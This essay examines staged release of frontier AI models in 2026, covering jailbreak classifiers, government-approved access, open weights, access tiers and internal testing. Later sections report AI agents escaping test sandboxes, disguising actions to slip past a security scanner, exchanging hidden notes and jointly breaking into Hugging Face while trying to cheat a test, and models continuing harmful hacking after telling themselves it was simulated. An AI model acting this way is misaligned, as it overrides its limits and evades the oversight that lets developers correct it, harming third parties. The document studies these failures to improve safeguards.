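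Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the filters as smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that check each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic deliberately sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless too. These extra blocked requests form a "safety margin", so someone who slightly tricks the classifiers will usually get help only with one of them, such as routine debugging, which is still far from dangerous.

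Filters can fail, and Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, the tricks that get around its safeguards. So Anthropic also trains the model to refuse harmful requests and monitors how people use it. Before Fable 5's launch, testers spent thousands of hours on its safeguards and found no universal jailbreak.

On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to point out flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objects that the officials' letter gave no details and that they had so far offered only verbal evidence.

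Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code, even the small and older Claude Haiku 4.5. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert who had reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research, said almost nobody in the industry saw any factual basis for the order.

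On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable 5 came back on July 1, after 19 days, with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon method in over 99% of cases but also interrupts ordinary programming more often.

Anthropic withdrew the models within hours, but it had already offered Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and they all lost access because of something weaker models could also do. Withdrawing a model from 50 known partners would have caused much less disruption. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, probably because officials could inspect a short list of organisations but not the general public.

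The dispute was partly about whether a safeguard either holds or fails. The government treated one bypass as grounds for a recall. Anthropic replied that by this standard no leading developer could release anything, since every filter in the industry has some narrow bypass. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has proposed scoring each jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
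- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much skill and effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily someone could find it.

The Amazon method would score low on the first point. That score seems a better basis for a decision than whether a jailbreak exists, because a jailbreak that gives people only what they could get elsewhere adds little danger. The scores can only cover reported jailbreaks, though, and a government may reasonably worry more about unreported ones.

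### Customers approved by the government

At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners whom officials had individually approved, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* rated the model below the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it didn't produce a complete, working attack by itself. OpenAI still wanted a phased release because the model was a large step up in capability and no set of tests could cover every way people might combine it with other tools.

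Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran further tests. OpenAI released the model to everyone on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began.

OpenAI said the preview would test whether the safeguards limited misuse and whether honest users could still get their work done. Twenty approved customers are a good test of whether honest users can work, but a poor test of whether the safeguards limit misuse, because nobody would have approved a customer who seemed likely to attack a bank. A developer that admits only trustworthy users has to learn about misuse from people it hires to attempt it, or from automated attacks. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time (measured on a standard AI chip) for automated attacks on its own safeguards. The weakness in Fable 5's filters also came to light through researchers, not through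 criminals among its early users.

Detecting misuse early is therefore the weakest of the four benefits when very few customers have access. It becomes more useful once access is wide enough to include some bad actors but still narrow enough for staff to read the alerts. None of the 2026 releases stayed at that level of access for long. GPT-5.6, for example, went from about 20 customers to the general public in one step.

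The episode also raised the question of who should choose the customers. A June 2 executive order set up a framework for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but participation was voluntary and officials had not worked out the details when OpenAI began its preview. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that appointees were deciding who got the newest model, with "No law. No process. No oversight." OpenAI agreed to the request but said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from defenders and others.

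These are good objections to the procedure, but they don't show that governments should stay out of release decisions. A government knows things about hostile hackers that a company doesn't, and it has less to gain from an early launch. Even Anthropic, which had just lost its two newest products to an official order, said governments should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as the law sets out a fair and open process based on technical facts. In June 2026 no such process existed, and each company had to negotiate for itself.

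### Holding back abilities

By late summer OpenAI was restricting abilities instead of whole models. In August it said it was slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safeguards, and on September 1 it rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, a rating it had given no model before. The evidence included an attack that Astra had built from two previously unknown flaws during testing. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026) quotes an OpenAI vice president as saying that the model could do this to "many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step.

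OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released Astra broadly on September 3 but limited advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers. OpenAI planned to give more defenders access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It admitted that the limits would also stop some businesses and public agencies from fixing their own security weaknesses, and that the safeguards might interrupt long tasks unrelated to security. By mid-November it had already released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

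On September 30, Google limited the release of its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, and withheld it from the public for the time being because of safety concerns, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Within six months, all three companies had decided that a leading model was too risky to release in full.

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 ended with everyone getting the full model. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company now sells that model only to vetted organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Everyone else gets Fable 5.2, the filtered version. Because this restriction is not a stage before public release, Anthropic never has to decide that hacking skills are safe for everyone, but the unequal access that was temporary with GPT-2 becomes lasting.

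### Rivals and open weights

A developer can restrict only its own models. If a rival reaches the same level a few months later, the restriction gains only those few months. The loss is smaller if the rival restricts its model too, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol, because attackers still face filters. The restriction loses most of its value when a rival publishes its model's weights.

Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026. The company had removed material on cyberattacks before training, which reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web. It published the weights on November 4.

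Removing the material was a sensible precaution for a company that planned to publish the model's weights. Filters, account checks and monitoring stay on the developer's servers, but whatever a model never learned is also missing from every copy. Still, Moonshot removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3.1 Pro's predecessor, which had scored 33%. The new model gained 48 points, and would have gained 57.5 without the precaution. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further on the missing material. Toh and Jain argue that, before an open release, developers should above all test whether a model's safeguards survive such deliberate retraining.

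For the 12 days before it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot could have withdrawn the model or added a filter. If someone found a dangerous bypass today, Moonshot could not take the model offline and train a new classifier, as Anthropic did over 19 days with Fable 5. Publishing the weights skips some stages of a release and also prevents a return to an earlier one.

Open-weight models also limit how long restrictions on closed models remain useful. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. If the gap in hacking ability were seven months, attackers would have an unfiltered equivalent of Mythos Preview by about November 2026, whatever Anthropic did with the original. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on one test doesn't show that it writes exploits as well as Mythos Preview, but defenders would be unwise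 to count on having much longer.

Open weights still have benefits. People can run the models privately, adapt them to neglected languages and inspect them independently. Nobody can switch the models off overnight, whereas Fable 5's customers lost access in June. For weak models these benefits easily outweigh the risk, because even a copy without safeguards can't do much harm.

### Who gets left out

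Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that restricting access to models is itself dangerous. He reasons that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, can always be used to do harm, so the only way to prevent misuse is to keep people away from the full model and offer them a narrow service. Those with full access would then become far more powerful than everybody else, and anyone who wants power would try to steal the model or get a job where it is kept. Howard would rather let everyone have powerful models, because he expects most people to use them to create and protect.

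His description fits 2026 quite well. The difference between Mythos and Fable is the gap he warned of, and most of Glasswing's launch partners were among the world's largest technology companies. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits for the participants and gave $4 million to organisations that support open-source software, which many of those companies depend on. When Anthropic limited what Fable 5 would do for AI developers, a critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said concentrating such capabilities was "net negative for humanity".

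One reason to start with big companies was that a repair to a major operating system or browser protects everyone who uses it, including people without access to the model. Howard's remedy also works less well for hacking than for most things. An attacker can use a flaw the day they find it, but a defender has to write a repair and then wait for millions of people to install it. If both got the model on the same day, the attacker would usually be ahead. That is a good argument for giving defenders a head start of a few months, but it doesn't justify permanently keeping the best tools from smaller organisations. Howard's objection is much stronger against a permanent restriction.

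Neowin reports that while Anthropic kept Mythos to a few companies, OpenAI gave thousands of verified developers more useful access to its security tools. This let more defenders look for flaws, but OpenAI had to rely on its identity checks to keep attackers out. In October Anthropic moved in the same direction with a verification programme that has three levels of access, where security teams apply for the level that suits their work.

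Toh and Jain want something similar for AI as a whole. They propose three tiers, based on what people need a system for.

| Tier | Intended users | What users have to show | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Students, teachers and the general public | Nothing, and they can stay anonymous | Open |
| Exploration | Researchers, developers and businesses | Their identity, with more checks as capability rises | Open or restricted, depending on capability |
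| Frontier | Vetted organisations with a legitimate need | Full identification, with a record of all use | Not available for public download |

A system's tier would depend on its capability, how independently it acts, how serious an error would be in its field, and its intended use and safety record. If these point to different tiers, the highest one applies, so a company couldn't put a powerful hacking model in the bottom tier by calling it a teaching aid. Toh and Jain would have public bodies such as national AI safety institutes, rather than developers, define the tiers and oversee access. This would be hard to enforce across borders. If an institute in one country put a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro in the top tier, people there could still download it from a company in another.

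### Would good safeguards make staging unnecessary?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who has tracked how AI companies handle safety, suggested that staged release might be superfluous. A developer would have little left to learn from a slow release if its tests reliably revealed dangerous abilities, it left a margin in case they didn't, its safeguards withstood attack, and it monitored how people used the model. He also thought most new models were too small an advance for the extra step to be worth much.

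But Stein-Perlman doubted that any company did all these other things very well. He also expected staging to become more important once fairly small advances could make catastrophic misuse possible. Events have moved in that direction. Mythos Preview was a jump of several months in exploit writing. Anthropic said its safeguards for Fable 5 were the strongest it had ever applied to a model, but it still had to add a classifier before the model could return. By Stein-Perlman's reasoning, staged release is now worth having as insurance against mistakes in everything else.

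His argument also leaves out the time that restricted release gives defenders. Even a developer that knew exactly what its model could do, and whose filters never failed, would have a reason to give security teams early access, because the next company to build such a model may have worse filters or may publish the weights.

He tentatively recommended withholding the riskiest features at first. Customers would get a leading model without the ability to train it further and without powerful "scaffolding", the software that lets a model plan and act over many steps. Or the developer could initially give these features only to users it trusted, or to few enough others that it could watch them closely. One commenter pointed out that users normally build their own scaffolding and that a developer would struggle to prevent this. Another thought rate limits and monitoring would prevent some of it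 for a short time. Both commenters were discussing misuse, but scaffolding also lets a misaligned model do more.

### Trusted users and untrusted models

Checking customers does little about misalignment, and a restricted release may even place a misaligned model where it could do the most damage. Glasswing's partners include makers of the world's main operating systems and a large bank, and they used Mythos Preview on their own software. Anthropic says that in the company's early tests, the model found nearly all of the flaws without human steering. These partners are about the safest customers a developer could choose to prevent misuse. But checking them would not stop a model with hidden aims from leaving a flaw unreported, or suggesting a repair that contained a new one, and the result might end up on a billion machines. Nothing in Anthropic's announcements suggests that this happened.

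A small release helps a little with misalignment. The developer has fewer conversations to monitor, and security engineers are better than most people at noticing a suspicious repair. But a few months without incidents among so few users would be very weak evidence that the model is aligned.

Protection against misalignment has to restrict the model itself. OpenAI did some of this with Astra. Fried reports that the new safeguards covered unauthorized actions by the model as well as malicious users. If the monitoring flags an action, a user of ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool Codex may have to review it, while a task running through the API stops.

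GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI didn't find out until a week later, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, but it had switched them off for testing. Restricting which customers had access would not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI itself was running the models.

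## Does staged release help when the danger starts inside the company?

The main model behind the Hugging Face break-in never had any customers. Staged release controls who outside the company can use a model, but the developer has usually run it for weeks or months before the first approved customer gets access. During that time, the developer trains the model on tasks that involve taking actions, tests it for dangerous abilities, and often lets staff use it to write code and do research.

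Releasing a model to staff first helps protect against misuse, because a developer knows its own staff and few of them want to attack a bank. It protects much less against misalignment. An AI company's computers hold the weights of its models, the code that trains the next one and the systems meant to catch misbehaviour, so a misaligned model may be able to do more damage there than in a customer's office. The first critical try could therefore come during a training run or a test, when nobody outside the company knows the model exists.

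### A model that kept trying

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a decades-old claim about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods and allowed limited, monitored use inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), this internal use revealed unwanted behaviour that the company's tests had missed.

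When earlier models met a barrier, they stopped and went back to the user, but the new one often looked for a way round it. In one case, it was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to post them on the public website GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way past the barrier that should have kept it off the internet, then posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries, so the company couldn't take everything back even at this first stage.

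In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised its actions to get past the scanner, and disclosed this purpose both to the user and in its written reasoning. OpenAI concluded that checking each action separately was no longer enough, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result that nobody would have approved.

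OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, made those sessions easier for users to inspect, and built a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it. Then it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI rated the ones they missed as low severity. One of these was a command that would have killed every program the model had permission to stop on that machine. It did no harm because it timed out, so the low rating was partly due to luck. OpenAI restored limited access, and by July 20 it had seen no serious attempt to bypass the safeguards in several weeks of use.

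This is good evidence for the graded view. The failures were survivable, people noticed them, and OpenAI had time to act before it widened access. OpenAI could hardly have learned the same things from its earlier tests, which it designed for models that gave up sooner. But the failures were unusually easy to spot, because the model wrote down what it was doing and why. Similar behaviour from a model that writes down less of its reasoning could go unnoticed for longer. And the repairs protected people only where OpenAI switched them on.

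### A break-in that people could have stopped earlier

On July 20, the day OpenAI published that account, its investigators linked unusual activity in its own systems to the break-in at Hugging Face. The new safeguards for long-running models did not help because OpenAI had deliberately left them off during the hacking test that led to the break-in (OpenAI, 2026).

The trouble had started in training runs in May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company meant many of the agents to work separately and offline, but they found ways to leave notes for one another and to reach the internet. The first note dates from May 12. One team saw some of this activity in late May. On July 4 the agents' activity crashed a shared system, and security staff rebuilt it, which also erased the notes. The leaders of the response didn't know how much the agents had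 been communicating, so the tests resumed. By July 8 the agents were exchanging messages again, and within days they had gotten into Hugging Face's systems.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. They found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face and that about 1,200 had exchanged some 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

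The agents were trying to cheat on a hacking test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they wrongly believed the grading system would also check how they had found it. The attack therefore did not improve their scores. Some agents refused to take part. One recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside its task and paused, then carried on when another agent told it to. Agents in Vaid's experiments followed their teammates in much the same way.

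OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and one of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, added that it "might be the last one we get". The graded view depends on such warnings, and this one did lead to changes, but nobody acted on the early signs for weeks. A company can learn from a failure only if the people who see it can get the work stopped. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

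### How Anthropic changed its mind

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models got into real systems at three organisations. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside partner that built the tests had left the connection open. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by then hadn't noticed anything.

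Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had read a random sample of 1,000 runs, it would have had about a 96% chance of missing all six. In fact, nobody had read the relevant records. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The finished model had been on sale for months when Anthropic found it.

Anthropic first judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because Claude had been told that nothing was real. In September it changed its mind, and it now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuit of a task. It regretted drawing strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote.

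In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software on a public site, and 15 real systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Researchers then reran parts of the task with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model wrote more often that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no sign in any of the incidents that Claude had hidden its actions, worked with other agents or pursued a goal beyond its task.

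Audits before release had not found misalignment this severe. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This improvement supports the idea that developers can learn from one model to the next. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated, so the lower rate may not hold on the real internet.

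Meta and Google have confirmed similar cases. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reports that a Meta model got into another company's systems during a test. The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes 44 incidents, documented by METR, in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

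### Is testing a safe first stage?

A test of hacking ability may be one of the riskiest settings in which a model runs. The testers switch off its safeguards, tell it to attack something and give it a long time to try. The main protection left is the barrier around the test. In 2026, OpenAI's barrier failed because of flaws that nobody knew about, and another failed because Anthropic's partner had set it up wrongly. In a separate AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

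Ordinary safeguards would have helped. OpenAI later found that running its models with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could make them more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test. Filters against hacking have to stay off during such a test, but a monitor can watch for an escape without lowering the model's score. OpenAI had such monitors for much of its internal work but didn't run them on these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

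That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident. In a similar check, Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but that a different monitor, which reads models' written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. That monitor also accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

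In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law, but the state has identified a real weakness in treating tests as a private first stage. Like people sharing the road with the first driverless cars, Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take part in a trial.

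Developers still have to test models before release, because otherwise they would find out what a model can do only after customers have it. A test of a powerful agent therefore needs its own safety argument, covering what the agent could reach if the barrier failed, who would notice, and how quickly they could stop it.

### Checkpoints before release

OpenAI has also begun to apply this idea to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI would like these documents to become full safety cases but calls that an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

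In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out three stages for a model: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers, with no live internet during training | Monitors follow everything the most capable models do, and pause the work automatically if a model gets online |
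| Use by employees | The internet and company systems | Tests beforehand of how the model behaves and of whether monitors can detect unsafe actions |
| Public release | Customers' tasks and tools | More safety tests, a review of alerts from internal use, and outside testing of the most capable models |

OpenAI tests the first stage's barriers by having teams of its own models try to escape. If staff order a research model to stop, the system can cut off its output within 35 seconds, and it cuts off the most capable research models if the control system stops working.

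A model's reach grows sharply between the first and second rows, when it gains access to the internet and the company's own systems. No customer is involved at that point, so rules that apply only to public releases would not cover the decision to grant this access, which is one of the most important.

Some evidence suggests that the new system works. In September, monitors detected a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. In the summer incident, agents first got online in late May, but the company didn't begin stopping the tests until July 19. OpenAI also held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But the September incident also showed that a barrier had failed again, within a month of OpenAI's report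 on the first incident, and OpenAI doesn't claim that its barriers can't be breached.

### Slowing down between models

Checkpoints inside one company don't help much if each new model arrives before people have understood the last. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers should therefore increase their models' capabilities more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

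Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares studying those models for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. This is the graded view applied to development, and it depends on the same premise, that lessons from current models will carry over to much stronger ones.

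He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators such as METR the sort of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this into principles for legislation, including outside audits and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He argued that developers can change the odds of disaster by what they do, so building AI is not like rolling dice. He still opposes stopping development altogether, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

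Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on making AI more capable. This adds a stage that ordinary staged release lacks, giving staff two weeks to find any serious flaw in a model before the model helps build the next one.

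Two weeks is short compared with how long people took to understand the failures of 2026. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident. OpenAI's agents left their first note on May 12, but the company didn't grasp how serious the problem was until July. The two-week wait will be much more useful if the developer spends it searching hard for trouble.

### How much time does a delay buy?

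In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project modelled the six-week delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or roughly 6% of the delay's length.

The difference makes sense because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so the big run can start with better methods than it would have had six weeks earlier. Other companies also keep working. The estimate doesn't measure what Anthropic does with the time, and if its engineers close a gap through which a model would have escaped, the delay will have been well worth it. But two or three days is almost no extra time for governments and other companies to prepare.

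The same group had suggested stronger measures in August. One measure in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training about nine months earlier, roughly 20 times as long as Anthropic's wait. The public would then probably get a model before its developer could use it to build the next one, which reverses part of the usual order of release. The new order makes sense as a protection against misalignment, because a model kept out of AI research has less chance to sabotage it or pass its own aims to a successor. Auditors would have to decide which of a model's tasks count as AI research, which the group thinks is possible with some practice.

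The group would ideally limit risk directly, with independent assessors estimating how likely each company is to cause an irreversible disaster. As an example, it suggests a limit of about 1% per company per month. That sounds strict, but if three companies each ran that risk independently for 18 months, the chance of disaster would be

1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 0.42, or about 42%.

The group acknowledges that such a limit would be enormously high by aviation standards. It offers the figure because, in its example, the chance of an AI takeover at full speed is 75%, and the United States acting alone might at best reduce that to around 40% while staying ahead of China. The group also says that even 1% a month might be extremely hard to achieve.

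A limit on risk has one clear advantage over a fixed delay. If a developer catches a model trying to influence its successor's training, the developer should withdraw that model until it has a remedy, and working more slowly would be a poor substitute. But to apply such a limit, assessors would have to estimate the risk of a kind of failure that has never happened, under pressure from companies that want a low estimate.

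### Who should set the pace?

Some critics accept the case for slowing down but object to leaving it to the companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei is probably sincere but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the company could revise them whenever they became inconvenient. Amodei compares outside evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires banks to accept supervisors and can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators who work beside far better-paid Anthropic staff to end up applying for jobs there.

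METR's record so far partly supports both men. It has publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. But Anthropic decided how much of METR's evidence the public saw, and METR had no power to stop a release. In his second essay, Amodei partly answers Karpf by asking for legislation, though Anthropic would still help write the rules.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that careless developers can make the risk much worse, but doubts that good engineering and moderate caution can make it acceptable. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's example will lead competitors to adopt better safety practices, which he calls a race to the top. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", and points out that a company that stays ahead to set a good example also pushes its rivals to go faster.

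More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to support an international system for slowing development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. They say that competition prevents any one company from slowing down alone. Anthropic's six-week delay suggests that one company can slow down a little, but if the forecasters are right, not enough to make much difference to when dangerous AI arrives.
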